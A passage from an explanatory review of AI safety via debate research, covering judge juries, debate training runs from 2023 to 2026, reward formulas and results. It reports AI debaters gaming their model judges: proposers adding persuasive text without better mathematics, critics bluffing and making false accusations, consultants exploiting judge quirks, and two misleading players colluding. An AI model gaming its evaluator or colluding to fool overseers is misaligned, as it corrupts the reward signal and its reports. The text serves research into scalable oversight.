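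Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued against relying on a single judge in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). As Carro and colleagues summarise it, they show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and they argue that a judge must be reliable in the worst case, over every claim a debater could reach. Average accuracy on a fixed set of questions does not measure this. Models trained on debate in 2026 learned to exploit the errors of a model judge.

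The debaters in Carro's trial had no such training. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems can already persuade people better than human experts. Earlier debates with human liars may therefore understate how far a model could steer a judge.

### Juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest that a diverse jury might reduce the danger. In the example with 32 possible claims, suppose three judges vote, each with an independent 5% blind spot. A liar now needs a claim that at least two of them get wrong. About 0.7% of claims qualify, so the chance of finding one among the 32 falls from 81% to 21%. With seven such judges, it falls below 1%. But if all the judges share the same blind spot, the chance stays at 81% however many there are.

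Carro and colleagues tried several ways of combining human judgments.

| Method | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

In the discussions, either two to four people met in a chat room with a coordinator for three to ten minutes, or one person exchanged messages with two models that argued opposite sides. Neither kind of discussion significantly changed accuracy, but people were on average 13 to 15 points more confident after both kinds than they had been before the debate.

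Voting did better, and both rises were significant (p = .028). In a weighted vote, a judge with a confidence of 90 can outvote two others with 30 and 40. However, the researchers formed the 72 groups of three afterwards, from people who had read the same debate but never met as juries. Those people had improved by about 13 points individually, so debate itself accounts for most of the groups' gain of 19 points. After the debate, weighting by confidence gave the right verdict in 47 groups and a simple majority did so in 45, a difference too small to favour either method.

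The groups' beliefs mattered much more than the voting rule. When most members held the true general belief, the weighted vote after the debate was right 86% of the time. When most held the false one, it was right 44% of the time, the same as a single judge with that belief. The 65.3% average covers equal numbers of both kinds of group. This fits the warning about shared blind spots, and a larger jury drawn from the same population could be even less accurate. If each of 101 independent judges had a 44% chance of being right, their majority would be right only about 11% of the time.

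Panels of models showed the same weakness. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, increasing the panel from three to seven did not significantly improve its verdicts. Forcing three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%, and the drop was largest, from 93% to 82%, in panels where most judges had started with the true belief. In panels of copies, a judge in the minority often switched to the majority view, and was more likely to switch when the minority view was right. Carro and colleagues note that this could challenge the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But it doesn't test that premise directly, because these judges were discussing a verdict with one another and had no reward for exposing a mistake.

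When seven judges were drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% (p = .006), while seven copies of one model went from 51% to 48%. This is the study's best support for diverse panels, but the mixed judges also had different demographic personas, so it is unclear whether the models or the personas made the difference. The researchers did not test voting with mixed panels. The debaters defended statements that the researchers had fixed in advance, so no panel faced a dishonest debater that could search for a mistake its members shared.

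## Training debaters to win, 2023 and 2024

For five years after the 2018 proposal, researchers tested debate mostly with people, search programs, and language models that had not been trained to debate. Two projects, one at Anthropic in 2023 and the other at New York University in 2024, then adjusted a language model's weights according to how well it convinced a judge in debates. Both used the QuALITY stories in the hidden-text setup, and a program checked the debaters' quotations. The models and scores are long out of date, but the design of these runs explains what later ones had to change.

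### Anthropic's run with Claude 2

Ansh Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, described training versions of Claude 2 as both debaters and judge. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had run into trouble because the models did not engage with their opponents' arguments and lost coherence over several rounds. He therefore had each debater give a single speech without seeing the other's. A training step went as follows:

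1. The same model writes one argument for each of the two answers.
2. The judge reads the question and both arguments.
3. Each argument receives a reward equal to the judge's raw score (logit) for its answer minus the raw score for the other answer.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, makes the model more likely to write arguments like the winning one and less likely to write arguments like the losing one.
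5. On a random share of the debates, the judge also learns from the answer key.

The difference in step 3 equals the natural logarithm of the odds. If the judge assigns an answer a 75% probability, the debater defending it receives about 1.1 and the opponent receives −1.1. At 95%, the rewards are about 2.9 and −2.9. At first, a separate model also scored the arguments, but this turned out to be unnecessary.

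Radhakrishnan trained on 1,586 questions and tested on another 500. For comparison, he trained a second judge that saw the questions and answers but no arguments.

| Training step | Judge with arguments | Judge without arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The second judge learned nothing that helped with new questions, so the first judge must have become better at using the arguments. The debaters also improved, with later versions beating earlier ones more often, and best-of-N selection added to the effect of training.

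However, judges were not clearly more accurate when the debaters were stronger, which Radhakrishnan thought probably reflected the limits of the models at the time. The 4.6-point gain in the table compares different versions of the judge, each averaged over the same kind of debates, so it mainly measures what the judge learned from the answer key. Radhakrishnan also found that accuracy depended heavily on whether the honest or the dishonest debater was stronger, though less so with the trained judge.

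Hard questions have no answer key, so Radhakrishnan suggested, as a next step, training the judge on tasks that do have one, freezing the judge, and then training the debaters on a new kind of task. This would test whether the judge's skill carries over to the new task.

One clear benefit of training the judge alongside the debater was that judge exploitation stopped being a problem. In initial experiments with an untrained judge, the debater learned phrases that swayed the judge. For example, it would open its case for a wrong answer by conceding that the right one might look correct "at first glance".

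### A calibrated judge

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael tested whether training the debaters would help a fixed judge, and reported the results in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and debated for two turns. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, a much stronger model whose only disadvantage was that it could not see the story.

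GPT-4-Turbo was a flawed source of reward because its stated confidence poorly reflected its accuracy and it agreed with an untrained consultant 72% of the time, although half the consultants were defending a wrong answer. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, said that the judge in Khan and colleagues' consultancies had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Comparing debate with consultancy would then partly measure how gullible the judge was.

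Arnesen and colleagues corrected this by training the judge to predict the verdicts and confidence of the human judges in the two earlier studies, using 851 debate and 760 consultancy transcripts from those studies. The researchers did not replace wrong verdicts with the right answers, so about 10% of the verdicts used for training may have been wrong. The most reliable probabilities came from the likelihood the trained judge gave to each debater's name when it announced the winner, rather than from the percentage it wrote down.

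### Turning debates into preferences

The debaters first learned to imitate 2,574 speeches by human debaters and GPT-4-Turbo. They then trained with a modified form of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Ordinary DPO takes two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the better one more likely relative to the other. It needs no separate reward model. The researchers chose DPO because it was easier to implement and tune than PPO.

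The value of an opening speech depends on what follows, so the researchers estimated it by branching the debate. One debater writes two versions of its first speech, and each version continues as a separate debate. In each of these, the same debater writes two versions of its second speech. The judge scores the four resulting transcripts.

Suppose the judge's final confidence in this debater's answer is 0.9 and 0.7 in the two transcripts that begin with the first opening, and 0.7 and 0.5 in the two that begin with the second. The openings then score 0.8 and 0.6, the averages for their transcripts. Each second speech gets the score of its own transcript. This gives three pairs to learn from, one of openings and two of second speeches.

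For two speeches y₀ and y₁, training minimises

L = H(P, P_θ) − α π_θ(y_w),

where

P = σ(γ r(y₀) − γ r(y₁))

and

P_θ = σ(β [log(π_θ(y₀) / π_ref(y₀)) − log(π_θ(y₁) / π_ref(y₁))]).

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r(y) | The speech's score, which is the judge's average final confidence in the speaker's answer |
| γ | How strongly a difference in scores counts (7 for debate) |
| σ | The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number t into a probability |
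| P | The target, meaning how strongly the model should prefer y₀ to y₁ |
| π_θ(y) | The probability that the model in training writes speech y, given the prompt |
| π_ref(y) | The same probability for the reference model, a copy from before this training |
| β | How strongly training holds the model to the reference (0.5) |
| P_θ | The preference implied by how far the model has moved from the reference |
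| H | Cross-entropy, which is lowest when P_θ equals P |
| y_w, α | The speech with the higher score, and a small weight (0.005) for making it more likely |

The paper prints a plus sign before the last term of L. Since that term is supposed to make y_w more likely, it needs a minus sign when training minimises L.

For the two openings, P is σ(7 × 0.2), or about 80%. Ignoring the small last term, P_θ reaches 80% when the ratio of the first opening's probability to the second's is about 16 times what it was in the reference model. If the scores had been 0.61 and 0.60, the target would have been only 52%, and the ratio would have needed to rise by about 15%. Ordinary DPO treats both cases the same because it uses only which speech was better. In a trial with one round of training, the version that used the judge's confidence did better than ordinary DPO.

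The researchers ran two rounds of this training. Each round added 7,512 pairs from debates on 1,252 questions, with the model defending each answer in turn.

### Skill and judge accuracy

To measure skill, Arnesen and colleagues saved the model at several points in training and had these checkpoints debate one another. Some answers are easier to defend, so each pair of checkpoints debated every question twice, swapping sides. The checkpoint with the higher average confidence from the judge won. The researchers used the results to calculate how often each checkpoint would beat an average opponent. This win rate rose from 31% before DPO to 67% afterwards.

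Judge accuracy, measured separately in debates between two copies of the same checkpoint, rose by 4 percentage points during the debaters' training (p < 10⁻⁶), while the judge stayed the same. This was the first evidence that training debaters to win could help a judge.

The four-point gain amounts to about 17 of the 433 test questions. The p-value could not be this small with only one debate per question before and after training, so the test probably pooled many debates about the same questions. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a real gain on these questions than of a similar gain on others.

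The researchers also trained a consultant and tested it in three formats. The table gives average judge accuracy across checkpoints.

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant, assigned either answer at random | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | A consultant for each answer, read together | 75% |
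| Debate | Two debaters who can reply to each other | 77% |

The judge was no more accurate with fully trained consultants than with untrained ones, and none of the three formats showed a significant trend. The consultants did become more persuasive, as the judge accepted their answer 36% of the time before DPO and about half the time afterwards.

Debate beat single consultancy by nine points, but letting the judge hear two consultants side by side already gave a seven-point gain. Hearing two speakers instead of one may also explain part of debate's lead over a single consultant in earlier studies. Rebuttals seem to have contributed little, since one-turn debates worked as well as two-turn debates.

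The one-turn trials are a cleaner test of the training because debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge in a single turn, and only the speakers' training differs. The judge was equally accurate with both formats at the start of training. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was significant for all but the last consultancy checkpoint. Training against an opponent therefore taught the model to write speeches that were more useful to the judge, even though the opponent never got to reply.

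The speeches changed in ways that fit this result. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had before DPO. Trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this drop was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. An untrained GPT-4o judge ranked the same debaters almost exactly as the original judge did (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned to appeal to the original judge's quirks.

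The gain is still weak evidence about supervising stronger models. The hidden-text setup has limits, and an 8-billion-parameter model may not have been able to find the kinds of deception that a stronger one would. It is also unclear why a link between debater strength and accuracy appeared in the 2024 run but not in the 2023 run. The number of turns does not explain the difference, because accuracy also rose in the one-turn debates.

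### Why assigned sides leave the main question open

Both projects measured how often the judge was right. They could not show whether training made the model's own answers more correct, because the model defended whichever answer the prompt assigned. On every question, it defended the wrong answer as often as the right one.

Both speeches in a DPO pair defend the same answer, so no comparison favours a right answer over a wrong one. The target is 80% whether a better speech raises the judge's confidence in a right answer from 0.6 to 0.8 or in a wrong answer from 0.2 to 0.4. Half of the 7,512 pairs in each round taught the model to defend a wrong answer more convincingly. The reward in the Anthropic run had the same limitation, since it could change how the model argued for a given answer but not which answer it gave.

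Such training might still affect answer accuracy indirectly. Practice at finding evidence could help a model answer questions, and practice at defending falsehoods could make it less truthful. One way to test this would be to have the model choose an answer before and after training. Arnesen and colleagues did this before DPO, when the model chose the right answer to defend 66% of the time, and used its choices to sort the questions by difficulty. They reported no such figure for the fully trained model.

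Assigning sides guarantees that a debater argues for a wrong answer, but this tests the judge only if that debater argues competently. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (2024) describes a project in which people who could not program judged arguments about what a piece of code would output. The researchers dropped the project in that form, partly because GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

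If the judge is right 77% of the time, a debater that can choose its side would usually do better defending the right answer, except on questions the judge tends to get wrong. A model that can write any answer could also look for answers that exploit the judge, which it can't do when given only two fixed options. Testing this requires a proposer that writes its own answer and earns its reward by defending it, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026).

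## Reinforcement learning on debate to improve answers, 2026

In July and August 2026, three teams published studies in which the proposer wrote its own answer and scored well only if a judge accepted it. This let them measure whether training improved the proposer's answers, which the 2023 and 2024 runs had left open. Two teams used reinforcement learning, and the third used best-of-N selection as a substitute that takes less compute. All three chose tasks with an answer key but did not use the key to compute the debate rewards.

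### One step of training

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most detailed of the three studies, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in August. One model plays both proposer and critic, with different instructions for each role. A debate runs as follows:

1. The proposer receives a mathematics problem, reasons in private, and then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
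2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, but not the proposer's private reasoning. It also reasons in private and then writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, the judge, reads all of this and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does so eight times independently, because it may give different verdicts on the same text.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives the rest. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
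5. The learning algorithm makes highly rewarded solutions and critiques more likely. The judge stays the same throughout.

The two rewards always add up to 1, so one side can gain only what the other loses. Critiques that are too long receive a small penalty, and badly formatted responses receive a larger one.

A reward of 0.75 is of little use to the algorithm without the rewards of other responses for comparison. For each problem, the program therefore picks one turn at random to train. If it picks the critique, the model writes one solution and several critiques of it, and the judge rules on each critique. Because the solution is the same, differences in reward come mostly from the critiques. If the program picks the solution, the model writes several solutions and a separate critique of each. Each role gets about half of the training.

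After training, the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. In a blog post about the study, Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues for a client whether or not the client is guilty. They consider the debate successful if the proposer's first answers are correct and well behaved, whatever the critic wrote. This is a weaker requirement than that of the 2018 proposal, which was intended to make honesty the best strategy for both debaters.

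### Selection as a stand-in for training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, published its study in July. For each question, the team had a model write a large pool of solutions and critiques, then calculated which ones a proposer and critic would pick if each selected for the judge's approval. They did not train a model. In the main trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both debaters. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered only "yes" or "no", and the probability it gave to "yes" was the solution's score.

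In this study, best-of-n can draw the same solution more than once. If the pool contains N solutions ranked from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest), the probability of ending up with the solution of rank r is

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

The first term is the chance that no drawn solution scores higher than this one. The second is the chance that every drawn solution scores lower, in which case this one was never drawn.

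In this invented example, the pool has four solutions and n is 2. Solution A is wrong but looks good to the judge until a critic points out the flaw.

| Solution | Score without critic | Chance of selection | Score with critic | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.9 | 44% | 0.2 | 6% |
| B (right) | 0.8 | 31% | 0.7 | 44% |
| C (right) | 0.7 | 19% | 0.6 | 31% |
| D (right) | 0.6 | 6% | 0.5 | 19% |

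A solution picked at random is right 75% of the time. When the judge picks the better of two solutions, accuracy falls to 56% without the critic and rises to 94% with it. Selecting from more solutions amplifies the judge's errors as well as its correct judgments, so with ten solutions accuracy is 6% without the critic and almost 100% with it.

The critic can also select among critiques, using the same formula with the ranking reversed, because a lower score from the judge is better for the critic. If one critique of a solution leaves the judge's score at 0.6 and another lowers it to 0.2, a critic that picks at random produces an average score of 0.4. A critic that draws twice at random and keeps the more damaging result uses the more damaging critique three quarters of the time, which lowers the average to 0.3. The proposer then selects among solutions by these averages, which is why Arcadia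 Alignment calls the procedure nested. The procedure lets researchers strengthen one side without changing the other.

### What the critic added on 28 questions

The 28 questions came from three collections: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean. The team kept only questions that Sonnet 4.6 had solved in one to four of eight attempts, so that there was room to improve. They used few questions because each required more than 50,000 responses (50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique) and cost about $500.

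Without a critic, harder selection raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 points. On the programming problems, it made the proposer win more often but answer correctly less often, which is judge exploitation. Adding one ordinary critique lowered the proposer's win rate on the programming problems and raised its accuracy. A rebuttal by the proposer raised accuracy further on both the programming problems and the puzzles.

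Lean proofs were the exception. A critique helped there too, but a rebuttal lowered accuracy while the proposer won more often. To test whether debate helped only because it used more text, the team let a proposer without a critic use as much text for thinking as the longest debates had used. Debate still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs.

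Making the critic select its most damaging critique had almost no effect on the proposer's accuracy in any of the three domains, and neither did selecting the best rebuttal. Arcadia Alignment concluded that a fixed critic, which follows its instructions and never adapts, was enough on most of these questions. It also said that the trial could not show whether strengthening the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. Stronger selection relies on fewer of the sampled critiques, so the estimates become noisier where an effect would be largest.

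Opposite effects on different problems may also cancel out in the average. On five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic helped, usually because it found an input on which the program failed. On another problem, even the best critic could not find such an input, and stronger selection made the result worse.

In one published debate, the judge rightly rejected a solution because of a faulty counterexample. The problem asks how many random steps a walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a branching network. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the one worked example. In a smaller case, where the walker starts in the middle of three points in a row, the formula gives 6 steps. A weak critique also gave 6 and so raised no objection, and the judge put the solution's chance of being right at 59%. A strong critique gave 4, and the judge's probability fell to zero.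 The true average is 5, because the first step always reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four steps on average. The strong critique was right that the formula fails, but the judge did not notice that the critique's own figure was also wrong.

A follow-up analysis in a comment under the post found that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot. Searching for the single most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. A developer might therefore gain more accuracy from several independent critics than from one very strong critic.

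### A run in which the judge came to reject right answers

In July, another team used reinforcement learning on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The shorter debate format ended after one critique of the proposer's solution. In the longer format, the proposer replied to the critique and the critic spoke last. Two comparison runs had no critic. In one, called consultancy, the judge decided the reward from the solution alone, and in the other the reward came from the answer key.

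Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 problems, and a run of 100 steps cost about $250. The algorithm compared the proposer's reward in each debate with the proposer's average over the eight debates on that problem, and did the same separately for the critic. Qwen became more accurate in every run, whereas the small models that Guan and Hou had trained on prover-estimator debate hardly changed. With the Llama judge, the answer key did best, consultancy did worst, and both debate formats ended in between.

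The judge's verdicts did not improve along with the answers. In the longer format, judge accuracy fell sharply after about 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to forcefully condemn nearly every solution, whether or not it had found a real flaw. It sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The answers could still improve as long as right ones won more often than wrong ones.

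The result is preliminary because each curve came from one run with one random seed. The researchers also put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for consultancy, and they did not test a fixed critic. When a copy of Qwen was the judge, the runs no longer differed clearly, because that judge could already classify solutions almost perfectly at the start. Kenton and colleagues argue that MATH was too easy for Qwen, which could solve most of the problems before training, and that the team had to limit Qwen's reasoning to leave room for improvement.

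### Google DeepMind's models and controls

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a private collection of problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. They trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. They started from a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that had learned from worked examples but not yet from this reinforcement learning. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

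The researchers compared debate with two other ways of rewarding the same starting model. In the first, the judge read the solution without a critique. In the second, an answer key gave a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, which shows roughly how well training could go with a perfect judge.

| Source of reward | Runs | Peak answer accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
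| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.30% | 75.85% |

A perfect judge would have added 4.67 points (77.30 − 72.63). The critic added 2.11 points (74.74 − 72.63), so debate recovered about 45% of the gap.

The percentage sounds more impressive than a gain of two correct answers per hundred problems. It is also imprecise because it divides one small difference by another. Even if the reported intervals are taken at face value, the share recovered could be anywhere from roughly 15% to 75%.

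Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence, although the answers to a hard problem tend to all be wrong. If the answers carried only as much information as a quarter as many independent ones, the probability would be about 93%. Debate probably has the higher peak, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

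The researchers attach more importance to what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, answer accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. On real tasks without an answer key, a developer could not see the peak and would not know when to stop training, so staying near the best result matters more than the two-point difference suggests.

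### How well the judge held up

To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Let TP be the number of right answers accepted, TN wrong answers rejected, FP wrong answers accepted and FN right answers rejected. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

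In these invented figures, 70 of 100 answers are right in every row.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Proposer's average reward | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 84 | 0.61 |
| Proposer exploits the judge | 68 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.95 | 71 | 0.15 |
| Critic exploits the judge | 14 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 0.16 | 42 | 0.17 |

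In the second row, the judge reaches a fair number of correct verdicts only because most answers are right and it accepts nearly all of them. The MCC falls in this case and also when the critic exploits the judge, so the researchers could watch for both problems with one number. They defined reward hacking as a fall in the MCC during training.

Without a critic, the MCC fell steadily. The proposer learned to add text that swayed the judge without improving the mathematics. One such addition appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

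With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer did not develop the same habits, although it still took shortcuts. The judge kept working through the solution step by step. The critic often correctly pointed out missing steps, but it also objected to trivial ambiguities in the problem's wording, and these objections rarely won a majority of votes.

The critic's original instructions were to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but almost never by the end. A critic instructed to attack every solution ended up behaving the same way, so the reward had overridden the difference in instructions.

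To see which models were still improving, the researchers had proposers and critics from slightly different points in training play one another. The proposer stopped clearly improving about 40% of the way through training, and the critic after about 25%. The researchers found no sign of old tricks returning in cycles, a concern raised in the 2018 paper.

Debate's stability could be partly due to slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions, so the proposer changed less with each step. A run without a critic at the same low rate would also have taken longer to find the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues report no such run, though it would have made the comparison much clearer. Slower learning alone does not easily explain why the proposer reached a higher peak or wrote differently.

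### A weaker judge and a third turn

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could hardly solve a problem by itself, so it had to rely on the debaters. They also tested a longer debate in which the proposer could answer the critique.

Without a critic, the proposer exploited the weakened judge very quickly. A critique slowed the decline, and a critique with a rebuttal slowed it more. Answer accuracy was also lowest without a critic and highest with both a critique and a rebuttal. Training with the weakened judge, a critique and a rebuttal produced a proposer nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critique alone. Adding the rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge.

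Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals rarely changed a verdict, but they had not trained the debaters. Rebuttals may matter more once a critic has learned to make false accusations. In the runs with a weakened judge and no rebuttal, the critic relied mainly on bold false claims about the text of the solution or the problem, and the judge often believed them.

The proposer used its rebuttals largely for emphatic language and accusations of its own, which Kenton and colleagues say was not what they had hoped for. They still saw the judge return to the mathematical details when there was a rebuttal. The extra turn may have helped by cancelling the critic's advantage of speaking last, rather than by adding information. The July run with Qwen fits this idea, since its longer format gave the critic the last word and the judge got worse.

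### Players with instructions to mislead

In another set of runs, the researchers instructed the proposer to give a wrong final answer. Its accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the same peak as in ordinary runs. By the end, the proposer ignored the instruction and solved the problems. Kenton and colleagues think solving them was the easier way to win.

This happened both with and without a critic, so it mostly shows that a reward can override an instruction. With debate, accuracy again peaked higher and the judge remained more reliable.

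They also tried instructing both players to mislead the weakened judge. The critic was supposed to praise wrong solutions and attack right ones, so it would collude with the proposer whenever the proposer was wrong. The proposer still reached roughly the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate, but the critic kept inventing errors despite training, which made the judge's verdicts worse.

An instruction is a mild test, because a model that had acquired its own goal during earlier training might not give it up so easily. Kenton and colleagues leave that case to later work. In their blog post, they add that debate gives an accurate reward only if both sides are trying to win. Two copies of an already misaligned model could agree to fool the judge, so the researchers propose starting debate training before a model is that badly misaligned.

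### Exploitation carries over to new problems

A model usually gets a higher reward on the problems it trained on than on new ones. This gap was large when the reward came from the answer key and much smaller when it came from the judge, with or without a critic. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the gap widened for both kinds of reward, but much more for the answer key.

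A small gap may be a bad sign here. Kenton and colleagues say they do not understand the difference, but they suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, while a mathematical technique solves only some. A trick that exploits those mistakes on one problem would then work on thousands of others. If they are right, even a few training problems with an exploitable judge could affect a model's behaviour widely.

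Best-of-N selection cannot reproduce this effect because it chooses separately for each question, so the model learns nothing it can apply to the next. Arcadia Alignment lists this among the main limits of its method.

### Limits on what the critic may write

Debate training at Google DeepMind worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early trials without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to favour long critiques, correct or not. The critic also has a natural advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that withstands any attack.

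Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse and led to similar peaks. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the proposer's accuracy did not fall. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit.

A limit of 150 words may be too short to explain a subtle mistake. A critic that finds a gap in a long proof may need to restate an assumption, show where it fails and trace the consequences. If the explanation doesn't fit, the judge may accept the flawed solution. The problems in this study were short enough that the limit did little visible harm, but it may do more harm with a research paper or a large program.

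Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge exploitation unless developers restrict the players. They found the right restriction by trial and error, using an answer key to see when accuracy collapsed. On a task without a key, developers would have to choose the restriction another way, perhaps by tuning it on similar tasks that have one.

Several alternatives did worse than having no critic. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the proposer exploited the judge faster. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps, which should have made checking easier, lowered peak performance and made the subsequent decline steeper.

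### Whether the critic needs training

Arcadia Alignment found that a frozen critic gave nearly all the benefit. But Kenton and colleagues report that, in preliminary trials, debates with a frozen critic did about as well as training with no critic, or worse. They take this as evidence that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. If Arcadia Alignment is right, developers could skip training the critic, which is the most troublesome part of debate training because it led to bluffing and made word limits necessary.

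The two studies tested the critic to very different degrees. Choosing the best of ten solutions can make any particular solution at most ten times as likely, so a trick that appears in one solution out of 100,000 would appear in at most one out of 10,000. Reinforcement learning made one such trick appear in nearly every solution. A fixed critic might therefore be good enough to judge the solutions a model already writes, but fail against a proposer that has had thousands of attempts to learn what the critic overlooks.

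A fixed critic and a fixed judge can together be seen as one fixed grader. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will eventually find its flaws. Arcadia Alignment also allows for this possibility. It notes that a stronger critic may start to help only once the proposer has begun to exploit the fixed one, and some of its curves were starting to move in that direction.

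The critic's instructions may also matter. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic to concede, while Google DeepMind's main instructions told the critic to confirm solutions that looked correct, which it often did before training. A frozen critic that keeps agreeing with wrong solutions gives the judge another reason to accept them. This explanation is a guess, because Kenton and colleagues do not say which instructions the frozen critics had and give no figures for these trials.

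Another difference is that Google DeepMind's proposer and critic are the same network. Learning to find mistakes could make the model better at avoiding them, and freezing the critic would remove this benefit along with the stronger opposition. Kenton and colleagues worry that training the model in one role might instead interfere with its learning in the other.

Neither side has strong evidence. Arcadia Alignment's null result comes from 28 questions with wide margins of error, and Google DeepMind's contrary result comes from trials that the paper describes in a single sentence. A fair test would start two training runs from the same model with the same instructions and word limit, freeze the critic in one, and continue well past the point where a proposer without a critic begins to decline. The pressure explanation seems the most likely of those above, and it predicts that the frozen critic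 would help at first and then stop helping.

### Is truth easier to defend, or exploitation just slower?

Both training runs are consistent with the hope that debate rewards right answers, but they are much weaker evidence for Irving and colleagues' 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

The critic earns a reward only when the judge rejects the solution. Once the proposer is right about three quarters of the time, the critic can win on most problems only by misleading the judge. It had some success at this in both training runs, and in the July run it eventually won against most correct solutions. If refuting a lie were easier than telling one, the proposer should have been able to expose these attacks. The test was unfair because the proposer had no chance to reply in most of the debates, but when it could reply, it often answered with rhetoric.

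A further experiment at Google DeepMind suggests that a true verdict can be hard to defend even when the critic is trained to defend it. The researchers froze the proposer and used the answer key to train the critic in two ways. The critic learned fairly well when it only had to say whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

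In Google DeepMind's experiments, the accuracy of the judge's verdicts stayed roughly level for a long time during training, and even with a critic the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) declined slowly. The verdicts should have become more accurate if truth had a growing advantage as both debaters improved. Kenton and colleagues think the rate of the MCC's decline may matter more for the proposer's accuracy than its starting level.

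The tentative explanation for debate's higher peak is that the critic kept the judge reliable for longer, so the proposer could keep learning mathematics before persuasion became a better way to earn reward. This requires only that the critic delayed the judge's decline, so the higher peak does not settle the matter either. An opponent had a similar protective effect on the frozen judge in the image experiment.

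The task also limited the mechanism by which debate was supposed to favour the truth. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters narrow a large dispute down to one point that the judge can check. At Google DeepMind, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, regardless of whether the reasoning was sound. A critic could find a real mistake and still lose, because a flawed solution sometimes ends in the right number. To be sure of the verdict, the judge would have to solve the problem again, which debate was meant to make unnecessary. Rewarding the proposer for sound reasoning would test more directly whether debate favours the truth, but it would require a reliable way to grade each step.

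## Whether debate training carries over to harder questions

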